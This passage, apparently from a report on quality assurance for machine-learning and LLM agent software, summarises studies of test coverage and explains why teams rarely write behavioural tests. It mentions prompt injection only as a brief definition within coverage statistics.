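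In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2024) read 1,588 test cases from 11 open-source projects, including Baidu's Apollo, to see what existing tests check. About 17% of the cases accepted any value within a tolerance. Many others checked that the software handled invalid input properly. Tests of bias and fairness were uncommon, at 6% in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision. The researchers chose only projects with at least five test files, so the study can't show how many projects do any testing.

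In a more recent study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (September 2026), Dai, Openja and colleagues reviewed 157 open-source LLM agent projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub.

| Type of test found | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
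| Tests with prompt injection or other adversarial input | 8 | 5.1% |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an agent will follow them. Some of the security tests, such as a check that a browser agent cannot open a forbidden site, resemble the rules for agents' steps. The counts show only that a project contains such tests, not that they work.

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly ten widely used agent systems were tested, focusing on the ordinary code that processes a language model's output, for example by reading a tool call and running the tool. On average, the projects' own tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code. When the researchers planted small faults in it, the tests detected an average of 34%, ranging from under 4% in RD-Agent to 71% in Kimi Code. The researchers then generated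 new tests automatically and found 88 previously unknown bugs that the existing tests had missed.

These figures mostly cover tests of the code around a model and include no separate count of invariance or directional tests. A project that lacks even code tests is unlikely to test the model's behaviour.

### Why teams do without them

One reason is upkeep, because developers have to update the tests' limits when the data changes and the expected answers when the product changes, and somebody has to investigate every false alarm. Google also notes that developers can't set a limit on a model's loss until they know what loss is achievable, so they can't write all their tests in advance, as some software teams do.

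Another reason is that nobody is clearly responsible. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google, and several assumed that other people would notice any problem. Some relied on the larger team that supplied their data, although that team's checks might not cover what the smaller team needed. Others relied on the engineers of the larger system that used their model, where a small model's errors could easily go unnoticed. One team discovered during the interviews that a thousand-line file producing its model's inputs had no tests.

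Teams also have no agreed way to tell when they have enough tests. A software team can measure how many lines of code its tests run, but Jordan notes that no equivalent measure has been established for a model's parameters.

The usual reply is that a few rules take very little effort. The model assertions that Kang and colleagues wrote were all short. In a small study by Yao and colleagues, 17 people took an average of 7.9 minutes to write assertions for three cases: the data, the model's structure and its performance. They had a tutorial and knew what to check, so the figure doesn't include the harder work of deciding which behaviours matter.

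The reply is convincing about the work of writing rules but less so about the work of maintaining them, which grows with the number of rules. A team can limit this work by starting with faults that users have reported, giving each rule a named owner, and deleting rules that mostly raise false alarms. It can also automate the tests gradually. Breck and colleagues' scoring system gives half a point for a test that a team runs by hand and documents, and a full point once the test runs automatically.
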